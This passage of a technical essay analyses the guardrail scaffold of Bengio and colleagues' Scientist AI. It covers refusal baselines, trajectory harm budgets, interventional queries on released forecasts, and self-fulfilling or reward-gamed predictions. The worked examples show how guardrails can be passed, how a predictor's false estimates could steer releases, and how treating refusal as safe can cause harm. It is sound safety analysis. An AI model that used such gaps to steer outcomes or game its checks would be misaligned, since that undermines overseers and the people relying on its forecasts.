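Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison assumes withholding an answer is the conservative option, meaning that a refusal leads to inaction and inaction is safe. They write that settings where a refusal carries its own risk need a separate analysis of the threshold.

A storm warning is such a setting. Suppose a coastal town relies on a Scientist AI for its forecasts, and people leave only if they see a probability of 0.5 or higher. The Predictor estimates a 0.7 chance that a storm will hit. If the scaffold publishes this estimate, people leave and the chance that someone drowns is 0.05, but if it refuses, they stay and the chance is 0.5. With "someone drowns" as the harmful event, publishing lowers the risk, so the rise is zero and the scaffold publishes the warning under any positive threshold. A threshold of exactly zero would block it, because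 the scaffold refuses whenever the rise reaches the threshold.

The result changes if the designers choose the harmful event too narrowly. Suppose they were worried about panic and chose "someone dies in a traffic accident tonight". The evacuation might raise the probability of that from 0.1% to 0.4%, a rise of about 1.4 on the log scale. That exceeds an α of 1, so the scaffold would follow its specification and withhold the warning, leaving the town with an even chance of a drowning.

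The guardrail can also let through a forecast that does too little to prevent harm. On another evening, the chance of a storm is 0.4. People treat any figure below 0.5 as an all-clear, so they stay whether the scaffold publishes 0.4 or refuses, and the chance of a drowning is 0.3 either way. Publishing doesn't raise that chance, so the scaffold publishes the forecast, even though people are in danger with or without it.

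A better null action would fix this second case. Bengio and colleagues allow a refusal to trigger a safe fallback policy. For example, the town could have a human forecaster tell people to leave whenever the scaffold refuses. The chance of a drowning after a refusal would then be 0.05. Publishing 0.4 instead of the order to leave would raise that chance to 0.3, an increase of about 2.1 in log-odds, so the scaffold would refuse and the order would go out. This works only if the town keeps a forecaster on duty, and mistaken refusals would also empty the town.

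Errors in the guardrail make the choice of fallback more important. The designers are supposed to set α low to allow for mistakes in the Predictor's estimates, which leads to more refusals. This is cautious if refusals are harmless. But if silence is the main danger, lowering α makes the town less safe, because each mistaken refusal in the 0.7 case raises the chance of a drowning from 0.05 to 0.5.

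The literature on side effects contains the same warning. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) begins its criticism of inaction baselines by observing that they don't always represent safe policies. For example, inaction is dangerous for a driverless car on a motorway, because the car stops steering. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail that checks an agent's actions needs a conservative default action or policy for when the proposed action looks too risky, but they don't say how to find one.

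### From one release to a thousand

A guardrail that checks releases one at a time can pass a series that is dangerous as a whole. Suppose the odds of some catastrophe are 1 to 10,000 if the system releases nothing, and each release adds 0.01 to the log-odds. Each release multiplies the odds by only about 1.01 and would easily pass a guardrail that limits the increase in log-odds to α = 0.5 or 1. But a thousand releases add 10 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. The odds are then about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69%.

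Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate condition on the whole *trajectory*, meaning everything the guarded system releases while it is in use. They compare the log-odds of harm under the full guarded policy with the log-odds under a policy of answering "noprediction" to every query. The difference must not exceed a limit called A_safe, which people set by judging how much risk is acceptable. In the paper's main theorem, a Predictor that exceeds this limit counts as "dangerous". Both log-odds use the exact posterior instead of the Predictor's own estimates, so a Predictor can't pass by underestimating the harm it causes.

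Checking each release separately doesn't guarantee that the system will meet this condition. Even with the exact posterior, the guardrail could allow a thousand small increases that together exceed A_safe. The paper therefore makes the condition a further assumption, which someone would have to check for each harmful event and each way of using the system.

If the number of releases is limited, the operators could divide A_safe among them. If A_safe were 0.70 and they planned 1,000 releases, each could add at most 0.0007. To enforce this, the Predictor would have to distinguish a harm probability of 1% from one of 1.0007%, which is far more precision than anyone could expect from a forecast about depositors. The scaffold could instead keep a running total, but releases that each added 0.01 would use up A_safe after 70 answers. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of such schedules to future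 work.

A budget also assumes that the separate rises add up to the total, which they may not. The guardrail compares releasing one answer with withholding it, keeping the rule for all other queries the same. Suppose users ask both whether the bank will fail and whether it will survive, and the scaffold would answer 0.95 and 0.05. Depositors panic if they see either number. Withholding one answer makes no difference while the other is public, so each has a rise of zero and both pass. Together, they raise the chance of failure from 0.10, if neither is released, to 0.95, a rise of 5.1 in log-odds.

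*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes a method that would avoid this. It compares an action with doing nothing at that step, assuming in both cases that the agent does nothing afterwards. For the bank, this means judging the first answer as if the second won't follow. The first answer then has the full rise of 5.1, and the second has a rise of zero because the damage is already done. For a fixed list of queries, these differences add up exactly to the difference between answering everything and answering nothing.

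The two baselines can also differ because people come to rely on the system. After a year of monthly forecasts, the bank has a 0.40 chance of failing if the system refuses one query. If the system had refused every query from launch, depositors would have stopped expecting a forecast, and the chance would be 0.10. A forecast of 0.5 therefore has a rise of 0.41 against the single-release baseline and 2.20 against the whole-series baseline. The whole-series comparison includes the harm from making people depend on the forecasts.

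Comparing the whole series of releases with constant refusal can miss harm that cancels out an earlier benefit. Suppose the system's forecasts have lowered the bank's chance of failing from 0.10 to 0.05, and a later release would raise it back to 0.10. This comparison would show no harm, while a check on the later release alone would show the rise from 0.05 to 0.10. In the side-effects literature, this is called the *offsetting* problem. An agent whose baseline is a world in which it never acted may finish its task and then undo the result to get back to that baseline. For example, it might save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, collect its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt.

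Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment removes the reason to put the vase back. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that it also removes the reason for desirable kinds of offsetting, such as preventing delayed side effects of the agent's own earlier actions. Suppose last month's forecast was 0.9 by mistake and the bank now has a 0.95 chance of failing. Publishing a correction would reassure depositors, so it would pass the single-release check, but not publishing one would pass too. The whole-series comparison counts the damage from leaving the error uncorrected.

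If the Predictor is trained as designed, none of these comparisons gives it an incentive to offset anything. In the work on side effects, the penalty is part of what the agent tries to minimise, so a poor baseline gives the agent an incentive to behave badly. A Scientist AI makes the comparison with a refusal in the scaffold, where it does not affect the Predictor's training. A poor baseline still makes the guardrail block or release the wrong forecasts, but people can change the baseline without retraining the Predictor.

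## Treating a released prediction as an intervention

The guardrail compares releasing a number with releasing a refusal, and it treats either release as set from outside by the scaffold. The formal argument of 2026 treats every release this way. It makes the release a variable in the Predictor's model of the world, alongside the bank's accounts and the depositors' mood. The Predictor can then forecast the effects of each possible value, and the scaffold chooses which one to release.

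The Predictor's answers are ordinary forecasts about hypothetical events, like a forecast of how higher interest rates would affect house prices. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same division of labour for a software patch. An agent proposes the patch, the Predictor forecasts its effects, and a deployment layer checks those forecasts against fixed thresholds.

### Seeing a warning and issuing one

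The right forecast can depend on whether a variable was set or observed. Suppose 10% of banks are weak, and a system issues a high warning for 90% of weak banks and 5% of sound ones. Without a warning, weak banks fail 60% of the time and sound banks 2% of the time. A warning frightens depositors, which raises either failure rate by 20 percentage points.

Out of 1,000 banks, 100 are weak and 900 are sound. Warnings go to 90 of the weak banks and 45 of the sound ones, 135 in all. Anyone who sees a warning therefore knows that the bank has a two-thirds chance of being weak. Its chance of failing is 2/3 × 0.80 + 1/3 × 0.22, or about 0.61.

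If someone picks a bank at random and issues a warning about it, the bank's chance of being weak is still 10%. Its chance of failing after the warning is therefore 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.22, or about 0.28. Without a warning, it is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.08.

| | Chance that the bank is weak | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a warning | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Seeing that there is no warning | 0.01 | 0.03 |
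| Issuing a warning | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Issuing no warning | 0.10 | 0.08 |

A depositor who reads a warning about an unfamiliar bank should use 0.61. A scaffold that has no other information about a bank should compare 0.28 with 0.08 when deciding whether to issue a warning. The difference, 0.20, is the warning's true effect. The gap between banks seen with and without warnings is 0.58, nearly three times as large, because most warnings go to banks that were already in trouble.

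A guardrail that used the wrong pair would make bad decisions. The log-odds rise by about 1.5 for issuing a warning and about 4.0 for seeing one, so with a threshold of 2 the scaffold would release the warning if it used the first figure and block it if it used the second. The error can also reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose warnings led supervisors to rescue some weak banks, which cut those banks' failure rate from 60% to 40%, and had no effect on sound banks. Issuing a warning would then lower the chance of failure from 7.8% to 5.8%. But 27% of the banks with warnings would fail, against 3% of the others, so a guardrail that relied on observed frequencies would block warnings that reduce failures.

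Researchers write the difference using the *do-operator*. P(failure | warning) is 0.61, and P(failure | do(warning)) is 0.28. *Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (Richardson, Peters and Halpern, 2025) gives the standard definition for a causal model, in which an equation determines each variable from its causes. Setting a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and keeping the other equations. In the bank model, the equation for warnings depends on whether the bank is weak. Replacing it with "always warn" removes that dependence, so the warning no longer carries information about the bank, but depositors still react to it.

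### What the Predictor has to answer

In the formal argument, Requirement 3.28 has two parts. Bengio and colleagues require developers to train the Predictor to answer queries of this form correctly:

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q))

Here y is the statement whose probability someone wants, and x is what they take as given. Q̃(a | b) is the prediction released in reply to a query about a, given b, and q is the value the scaffold would set it to. The two queries can differ. For example, if the question is whether a panic would spread, a could be the failure of one bank and y the failure of its neighbour.

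The other part concerns simulated consequences. Training may involve simulating the events that follow from a release, and the Predictor may do the same when it answers a query. In both cases, no signal must flow back through Q̃ into Q. For example, a simulation can show that releasing 0.9 would ruin the bank and make the forecast come true, but that result must not adjust the Predictor towards giving 0.9. This restriction is one component of consequence-invariant training.

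Bengio and colleagues use this arrangement to answer the objection that a forecast has no correct value to train towards if it changes the event it predicts. The chance that the bank fails depends on the forecast, which depends on the estimated chance. Fixing q from outside removes this circularity, because the prior, the dataset and q together determine the right answer to each query. The circularity returns only when the scaffold has to choose which q to release.

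Treating releases as interventions doesn't by itself stop the Predictor from steering events. The scaffold uses the Predictor's answers to choose a release, so false answers could change its choice. Suppose the Predictor falsely reported that releasing 0.05 would give the bank a 0.95 chance of failing. The scaffold would reject the reassuring forecast and might publish an alarming one that came true. The design provides a definite standard by which such an answer is wrong, but only training can make the Predictor unlikely to give it.

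### Building releases into the language

Adding releases to the world model creates a difficulty, because any statement can be queried, any query can have a release, and a statement about that release can also be queried. Bengio and colleagues handle this by building the Predictor's language in levels. The first level contains ordinary statements, such as "the bank fails in March". The second adds statements about the releases that answer queries about first-level statements, such as "the system publishes a figure above 0.5 for the bank's failure". The third adds statements about the releases that answer queries about second-level statements, and so on. Each new release statement refers only to statements from lower levels, so none is defined in terms of itself. The language is infinite, but every statement in it is a finite string of text.

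Every statement in the model is true or false, so a released number has to be written in binary, with one statement for each digit. With eight digits, a release of 0.75 is 11000000, and one more digit records whether the scaffold refused to answer. Setting the release means fixing all nine digits.

The model then divides its variables into past and future. The past variables are the records in the dataset, anything that could have helped cause them under any of the causal theories, and the theories themselves. Everything else is future, including all releases of the Predictor being trained. Bengio and colleagues allow only theories in which those releases cannot cause any of the records the Predictor trains on.

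Adding do(Q̃ = q) to a query may change the Predictor's probabilities only for future variables. If a bank's weakness led it to miss payments that appear in the dataset, the weakness is a past variable, and its probability should stay at 0.10 whether or not the scaffold issues a warning. The bank's failure next month is a future variable, so its probability may rise from 0.08 to 0.28 if the scaffold issues a warning. Issuing a warning also can't shift the Predictor's confidence from one theory of banking to another. Testers could check this without knowing how depositors behave, by asking about the same past fact with and without the intervention and comparing the answers.

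That check would miss some errors, because "past" here depends on the dataset, not the calendar. Suppose the bank lost a large sum last week, after the dataset closed. The loss couldn't have caused any of the records, so it counts as a future variable. A warning issued today can't have caused last week's loss, so a Predictor that understands interventions would not change the loss's probability. But a Predictor that wrongly raised that probability would still satisfy the rule about past variables.

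### When a model takes its own output as evidence

A system that ignores the difference between seeing and setting can form false beliefs from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in *sequence models*, which learn to predict the next item in a series and can then generate items themselves. Its smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and results, in which the opened box always contains the prize.

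The model then has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It picks either box with probability 1/2, which is reasonable. But if it then treats its choice as an ordinary observation, it concludes that the chosen box contains the prize with probability 1, when the correct probability is still 1/2. The model's choice isn't evidence of where the prize is because, unlike the expert, the model chose without knowing. Ortega and colleagues call these errors delusions. They remove the errors by treating the model's own actions as interventions, so that the model can learn from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

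They also simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model that imitates the expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any one other arm, to a third. But a model that treats its own pull as the expert's also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best. Together these changes double the odds, so the model is more confident in arm 3 after losing on it.

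Ortega and colleagues printed three runs of 20 rounds for this kind of model, and in two of them it settled mostly on a wrong arm. In the three runs where the model treated its pulls as interventions, it explored more and ended up mostly on the best arm each time. Six runs can illustrate the problem but are too few to show how common it is. The calculation doesn't depend on them.

A Scientist AI could make the same mistake with warnings. Suppose a bank has a two-thirds chance of being weak, based on its balance sheets, and the scaffold issues a warning for that reason. If the warning then appears as an ordinary fact in the context of the next query, the Predictor might treat it as the judgment of someone with separate information. A warning is 18 times as likely for a weak bank as for a sound one, so the odds of weakness would rise from 2:1 to 36:1, and the estimated chance of failure from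 0.61 to 0.78. A second warning based on that estimate would add more false confidence. Treating both warnings as interventions prevents this, because the balance sheets are then the only evidence of weakness.

The distinction matters only if the model lacks some of the information on which the actions in its records were based. If the Predictor's input already shows that a bank is weak, the failure probability is 0.80 whether the Predictor sees a warning or issues one. Ortega and colleagues accept that the error may be negligible in many practical settings, where the available observations include nearly everything relevant.

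Where it does matter, they advise treating an event and its set version as different symbols, which a model must learn separately. Three yes-or-no events have 8 possible histories. If each event might also have been set by an intervention, there are 64. Developers therefore can't assume that a Predictor will handle do(warning) well just because it handles ordinary warnings well.

Ortega and colleagues describe a training method that teaches the difference. The model takes an action, and an expert who can see the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done. Training scores the model on the probability it gave to the expert's choice. No signal passes back through the model's own action, which resembles the second part of Requirement 3.28. But the expert must be present to respond to situations the model created.

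In 2021, Ortega and colleagues regarded the problem as open when the model has only a fixed set of recorded demonstrations. When the model picks a different box from the one in the record, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Another record might begin with the model's choice, but the prize may have been in a different place that time. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence wouldn't fix this. The model needs hypotheses about the hidden facts behind the expert's choices, and the researchers didn't yet know how to build those into the training.

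A Scientist AI also learns from a fixed dataset, so it faces this harder version of the problem. Its causal theories, and the unobserved statements that the Explainer proposes, are meant to supply the missing hypotheses. For example, a theory could include the supervisor's confidential knowledge about a bank as a cause of the supervisor's warnings. Ortega and colleagues thought this kind of solution was necessary, but nobody has yet shown that it works at the scale the design needs.

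*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) offers a less demanding remedy for ordinary agents. Developers first train the model on recorded data, which teaches it most of the task, and then remove the delusion with a shorter period of training during live use. This remedy doesn't work as it stands for a Scientist AI, because training the Predictor on the results of its own live outputs would bring back the incentive to influence those results.

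### Learning the effects of forecasts from old records

The Predictor can answer do-queries about releases only if the dataset contains enough evidence about how people respond to forecasts. A first Scientist AI would have no records of its own releases, so it would have to learn from other forecasts, such as credit ratings, polls and epidemic warnings, and these can be surprisingly uninformative.

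Suppose a ratings agency has always published a failure probability for each bank equal to 0.1 times the number of loan payments the bank has missed. Each missed payment actually adds 0.05 to the bank's chance of failing, and publishing the forecast adds half of the published figure. A bank with four missed payments therefore gets a forecast of 0.4 and has a 0.4 chance of failing, of which 0.2 comes from the missed payments and 0.2 from publishing the forecast.

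Two false theories fit the agency's records equally well. In the first, forecasts have no effect and each missed payment adds 0.10 to a bank's chance of failing. In the second, missed payments have no effect and a bank's chance of failing equals whatever forecast the agency publishes. The theories give different answers only when a forecast breaks the agency's rule. If the agency published 0 for the bank with four missed payments, the bank's chance of failing would be 0.2 in truth, 0.4 under the first theory and 0 under the second. No number of records made under the rule could distinguish either theory from the truth. Both theories are simpler than the truth, so a prior that favours short programs would tend to give them more weight unless other evidence counted against them.

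Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved a general version of this result. If past predictions were a fixed function of the same facts that affect the outcome, the data can't show what effect different predictions would have had. They tested this on census data, with 200,000 training examples and simulated effects of predictions. A model given both the facts and the old predictions attributed the outcome entirely to the predictions. When a new predictor replaced the old one, this model made larger errors than a model trained without predictions.

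They found three situations in which the effect is recoverable. In the first, the old predictions contain some randomness, and in their experiments a small amount was enough. If the agency had given 0.3 to some banks with four missed payments and 0.5 to others, the first group would fail 35% of the time and the second 45%, and that difference would reveal the effect. In the second, the old predictions are rounded into categories, so nearly identical banks can get different ratings. In the third, the old predictor uses a more complicated formula than the one that links the facts to the outcome. The last two situations also require that the facts and the prediction contribute separately to the outcome, as they do in the agency example.

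All three require a record of the predictions, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that such data are scarce. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, also calls the difficulty of identifying these effects an important practical obstacle. Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures would help because they allow a fair comparison between publishing an answer and withholding it, though not between publishing 0.3 and publishing 0.5.

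Bank runs are harder still, because Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that a prediction about one person affects only that person. Depositors watch each other, and a forecast about one bank can cause withdrawals from another. Changing one forecast can therefore affect a bank differently than changing the whole forecasting system, so a Predictor that learned from isolated forecasts could misjudge the effects of a widely used Scientist AI.

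### Assuming that the future works like the past

Bengio and colleagues get from old forecasts to new ones by assuming that every future variable has a past variable with exactly the same causal mechanism (Requirement 3.32), so the dataset could already have reduced any uncertainty about that mechanism. They justify this by the idea that causal laws don't change over time. In the bank case, the mechanism by which depositors react to a Scientist AI's forecast must already have produced some past reaction, such as withdrawals after a ratings downgrade.

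This is plausible for the laws of physics, but nobody can predict a bank run from physics. The same mechanism of depositor behaviour may have to operate under conditions that no record covers. Suppose all past warnings came from sources that at most 30% of depositors trusted, and each percentage point of trust added 0.2 points to the chance of failure. Now a Scientist AI that 90% of depositors trust issues a warning. If the pattern continues, the warning adds 18 points. But if the remaining depositors join in once more than half are withdrawing their money, failure could be nearly certain. Both theories fit all the records, and in both the mechanism stays the same over time.

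An honest Predictor would give weight to both theories. That would raise its estimate of the harm and might lead the guardrail to refuse, which is the cautious result the design is meant to produce. Requirement 3.32 prevents the Predictor from inventing a special rule for the future, but the requirement can't supply evidence about conditions that haven't occurred. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues similarly recommend small, gradual changes for ordinary predictive systems, because conclusions become less reliable as predictions move further from those in the data.

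### Queries that the formal language leaves out

Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that their formal language can express "the scaffold released 0.8" but not "do(the scaffold releases 0.8)", so the queries in Requirement 3.28 are not yet part of the formal model. The guarantee that training has a single correct target covers only queries in the language. It therefore does not cover the do-queries that the guardrail and the definition of a dangerous Predictor both use.

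Their proposed repair replaces the do-operator with an ordinary statement about how something would respond. If we assume that a warning never saves a bank, each bank in the warning example belongs to one of three types. Out of 1,000 banks, 78 would fail with or without a warning, 200 would fail only with one, and 722 would survive either way. The probability of failure if the scaffold issues a warning is the probability that the bank belongs to one of the first two types, or 0.278. This matches the earlier figure but is an ordinary probability, with no do-operator.

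To make this work throughout, they would have to treat causal mechanisms as basic objects and include the definition of a causal model in the level-by-level construction, which they leave for later. The gap looks repairable, since causality researchers already have formal languages for statements about interventions, including the one that Richardson and colleagues use. However, the number of types grows quickly. An eight-digit release has 255 values, or 256 options with refusal, and a bank could respond to these in 2^256 ways. A practical Predictor would have to learn the pattern of responses without listing them.

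### Teaching the difference with small artificial cases

As one of two sources of training examples, Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling small parts of causal theories, working out what would follow from setting a variable, and writing the results as statements in do-notation. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) describes a related technique that combines a causal diagram with a language model to produce data about interventions. Such examples could teach a Predictor what the notation means, but they can be no more accurate than the theories behind them. A theory in which forecasts have no effect on depositors would generate thousands of examples with the same assumption.

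For the other source, the operators would set up small artificial situations in which a forecast affects its subject, and add the results to the dataset. For example, a program could read a released number and then toss a simulated coin, with a 0.8 chance of heads if the number is below 0.5 and a 0.2 chance otherwise. The operators could choose the released numbers at random, so the results would show the effect of each number without the ambiguity in the ratings agency's records. They could check the Predictor's answers against the exact rule, and no one would lose any money. The numbers would have to come from an ordinary script or an earlier Predictor, because the current Predictor's releases can't affect its own training data.

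These cases could show whether a Predictor has learned to treat a release as something set from outside, but not how depositors respond to a trusted forecast. Whether skill with simulated coins carries over to banks is an empirical question that the formal argument doesn't test. Randomising real forecasts would provide better evidence but would be worse for the people who rely on them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that regulations currently forbid lenders from assigning interest rates at random to see who repays.

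## When several answers, or none, would come true once released

Even if the Predictor can forecast the effects of every number the scaffold might release, the scaffold still has to pick one. Bengio and colleagues want it to release a number that is still the Predictor's estimate after the Predictor has allowed for the effects of releasing it:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

The q on the right is the number the scaffold releases, and the q on the left is the Predictor's estimate of what happens after that release. A number that satisfies this condition is a *self-consistent answer*. Some questions have several such answers and others have none.

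### Solving the condition

Suppose the Predictor predicts depositors' reactions exactly, so that the condition for the bank is q = f(q). Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95 each lead to a chance of failure equal to the forecast. For forecasts between 0.2 and 0.8, the condition becomes q = 0.05 + 1.5 × (q − 0.2), whose only solution is 0.5. There are therefore three self-consistent answers: 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. Over 100 such banks, publishing 0.05 for each would lead to about 5 failures and publishing 0.95 to about 95, and the forecasts would look equally accurate either way.

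The outbreak question has no self-consistent answer, because any forecast below 0.5 makes the probability 0.8, and any other forecast makes it 0.2. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold release the forecast with roughly the smallest gap from the resulting probability. Here that forecast is 0.5, which is 0.3 away from the resulting probability of 0.2.

This rule gives a good result in the outbreak example, but only by luck. A forecast of 0.499 has a gap of 0.301, almost the same as the gap for 0.5, but it leaves the probability of an outbreak at 0.8. If people took precautions only when the forecast was above 0.5, 0.5 would still have the smallest gap, and publishing it would do nothing to prevent the outbreak. The scaffold needs another criterion to choose between forecasts that are almost equally wrong but have very different effects.

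Finding the self-consistent answers to one question is easy if the Predictor is fast. With eight binary digits there are 255 probabilities to try, and the scaffold can test each in turn. It will usually have to accept a near match, because many probabilities, such as 0.05, aren't multiples of 1/256. Several linked questions are much harder, because even ten forecasts that affect one another have about 10^24 possible combinations.

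The condition also covers only one query at a time. Suppose one depositor asks whether the bank will fail and another asks whether it will survive. Either question alone could have 0.05 as a self-consistent answer, but if the scaffold gave that answer to both depositors, at least one forecast would be badly wrong. The scaffold can avoid this by adding its previously released answers to the context of each new query.

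### Why a gradual response guarantees an answer

A yes-or-no question always has at least one self-consistent answer if the true probability changes without jumps as the forecast changes. A forecast of 0 can't be higher than the probability that results from it, and a forecast of 1 can't be lower. Since the probability doesn't jump, it must equal the forecast at some point as the forecast rises from 0 to 1. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used this kind of argument about public predictions in 1954, and Herbert Simon did the same for election forecasts that year.

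Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to extend the result to any finite number of outcomes. They also note that there is exactly one self-consistent answer if any change in the forecast changes the true probabilities by at most a fixed fraction (below 1) of that amount. The bank example doesn't meet this condition between 0.2 and 0.8, where each extra percentage point on the forecast adds 1.5 points to the chance of failure.

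The outbreak example has no answer because the probability jumps from 0.8 to 0.2 at a forecast of 0.5. If precautions instead increased gradually as the forecast rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the probability would fall in a straight line from 0.8 to 0.2, and a forecast of 0.5 would lead to a probability of 0.5.

A Predictor's uncertainty can smooth out a jump in the same way. Suppose people react all at once, but the Predictor treats every threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 as equally likely. At a forecast of 0.5, it gives even odds that people will take precautions, so it estimates the probability of an outbreak at 0.5. The forecast satisfies the condition, although the true probability will be either 0.8 or 0.2. The forecast is still honest, because 0.5 is the right estimate when the threshold is unknown. But the accuracy of a self-consistent answer is limited by the Predictor's knowledge of how people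 react.

### What the posterior leaves undecided

The exact posterior gives a definite answer about what would follow from each possible release, such as 0.05, 0.5 or 0.95, but those answers don't determine which one to release.

An artificial example from Bengio and colleagues shows how much this choice can matter. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and releasing any probability from 0.25 to 0.75 for an upward move makes that probability correct. Over 100 steps, a scaffold that always released 0.75 would move the number up by about 50, and one that always released 0.25 would move it down by about the same amount, even though every forecast from both would be correct.

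Under Requirement 5.19, explicit, audited criteria must govern this choice. They can include calibration on the fixed dataset, the gap between a forecast and what follows from its release, and the Predictor's estimates of harm. In the bank example, the three candidates come from the same Predictor and all have a gap of zero, so only the harm estimates can distinguish them. If the harmful event is the bank's failure, the scaffold releases 0.05.

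Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the answer that commits the least about the future, which here would be 0.5 instead. The bank's chance of failing is 0.10 without a forecast, so publishing 0.5 makes failure five times as likely and is not a neutral choice.

The July 14, 2026 version of the paper by Bengio and colleagues is inconsistent about whether the scaffold releases a self-consistent answer. In Definition 5.9, on how the guardrail measures harm, the released number is an exact or approximate solution of the condition. In Definition 5.11, on the guarded system that the safety theorem covers, it is Q(y | x), the Predictor's ordinary estimate.

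The two numbers can differ. Suppose the Predictor expects the scaffold to release 0.05 with probability 0.8, and 0.5 or 0.95 with probability 0.1 each. Its ordinary estimate of the chance that the bank will fail is the average of the chances that would follow each release, weighted by how likely that release is, which is 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.095, or 0.185. If the scaffold released 0.185, the true chance of failure would be 0.05.

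This matters mostly for accuracy, since the guardrail can check the effects of whichever number the scaffold proposes. But the theorem classifies a Predictor as dangerous according to what the guarded system releases, so the two definitions could classify the same Predictor differently. Definition 5.11 may just be loosely worded. Elsewhere, the paper says the released number may differ from the Predictor's estimate.

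### Whether the scaffold is steering

A critic could say that choosing which self-fulfilling answer to release is still steering, only now done by the scaffold instead of the network. Bengio and colleagues reply that people can inspect the scaffold's criteria, and that the need to choose gives the Predictor no reason to develop hidden goals.

The reply is good but incomplete. A depositor who learns that the scaffold has a rule favoring forecasts that keep banks open can object to that rule, and an auditor can check whether the scaffold follows it. Neither could do this if the preference were hidden inside a neural network.

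But inspecting the rule doesn't show whether the estimates it uses are right. Suppose the Predictor wrongly predicts that a forecast of 0.05 would look like a cover-up and cause a panic. The scaffold would follow its rule correctly and release 0.5. About half of the banks in this position would then fail, as forecast. Nobody would see how many would have failed after a forecast of 0.05, so the mistake could stay hidden. An audit of the scaffold therefore also needs independent evidence of how people would react to forecasts it doesn't release.

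### When people disagree about the better outcome

Almost everyone would prefer the bank to survive, but people disagree about who should win an election, which makes that case harder. Suppose a Scientist AI publishes the probability q that candidate A will beat candidate B, and some supporters of whoever looks likely to lose stay at home. A's true chance is 0.3 if q is 0.4 or less, rises linearly to 0.7 at q = 0.6, and stays there. With no forecast, it is 0.55. The self-consistent answers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

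The scaffold releases 0.3 if the designers count a victory for A as the harmful event, and 0.7 if they count a victory for B. Choosing an event that both parties want to prevent, such as a riot, can still favor one side. Suppose A's supporters are more willing to riot, so that the chance of a riot is 2% if A wins and 4% if B wins. The overall chance of a riot is then 2.6% after a forecast of 0.7, 3.0% after 0.5 and 3.4% after 0.3. The scaffold would therefore release 0.7, which helps A, and any party that knew the rule could gain by threatening violence.

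The guardrail wouldn't prevent this. The chance of a riot after a refusal is 2.9%, so even the forecast of 0.3 raises the log-odds by only about 0.16.

Different rules for choosing among the self-consistent answers lead to different results:

| Rule | Bank | Election |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted harm (bank failure or a riot) | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Least commitment about the future | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smallest change from publishing nothing | 0.05 | 0.5 |
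| Lowest expected squared error | 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.3 or 0.7 |

Choosing the answer closest to what would happen without a forecast isn't neutral either, though it seems reasonable in both cases. If the bank's chance of failing without a forecast were 0.6, this rule would select 0.5 over 0.05 and reject an honest forecast that would almost certainly have saved the bank.

For elections, the designers could run the guardrail twice, once with A's victory as the harmful event and once with B's. A threshold of 0.5 would block forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7, which move the log-odds of A's victory by about 1.05 and 0.65. It would allow a forecast of 0.5, which moves the log-odds by 0.20. That forecast would still lower A's chance of winning by five percentage points, which A's supporters might reasonably resent. A threshold of 0.1 would block all three forecasts, so the AI could only refuse to answer.

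Bengio and colleagues describe choosing the right harmful event as a very difficult normative question, and they don't resolve it. Inspecting the scaffold is still useful in an election, since both parties can find out which rule it follows and complain about it. But the parties may never agree on a rule, and the scaffold has to follow one, even if that rule is to always refuse.

### What happens if accuracy after release earns a reward

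Rewarding the system for forecasts that turn out to be right would not avoid these choices. A self-consistent forecast q has an expected squared error of q(1 − q), so in the bank example 0.05 and 0.95 earn a higher expected reward than 0.5. Those two forecasts earn the same expected reward, although the bank almost certainly survives under one and almost certainly fails under the other.

A reward for accuracy can also favour a forecast that isn't self-consistent. Suppose a different bank's true chance of failing is 0.225 + 0.25q once the system publishes a forecast of q. The only self-consistent answer is 0.3, with an expected squared error of 0.21. If the system publishes 0.2 instead, the true chance is 0.275. The forecast is wrong by 0.075, which adds about 0.006 to the expected squared error. But failure has also become less likely and so easier to predict, which subtracts about 0.011.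 The total is 0.205, so the forecast of 0.2 scores better than the self-consistent one.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule, including squared error, avoids this problem in general. For every such rule, there are cases with a single self-consistent answer in which some other forecast scores higher. If the outcome's probability responds smoothly to the forecast, and that response is chosen at random under fairly mild conditions, the highest-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability that follows it, unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The original bank example is an exception because its response is flat around 0.05 and 0.95, so a small change to either forecast doesn't affect the bank and the system gains nothing by making one.

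They also limit how large the error can be. For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, the error in the highest-scoring forecast is at most the steepest slope of the response multiplied by the forecast's distance from 0.5. For the bank with a self-consistent answer of 0.3, the slope is 0.25 and the highest-scoring forecast is 0.3 away from 0.5, so the limit is 0.075, which equals the actual error. The possible error is therefore smaller when the response is weaker, and largest when the forecast is near 0 or 1.

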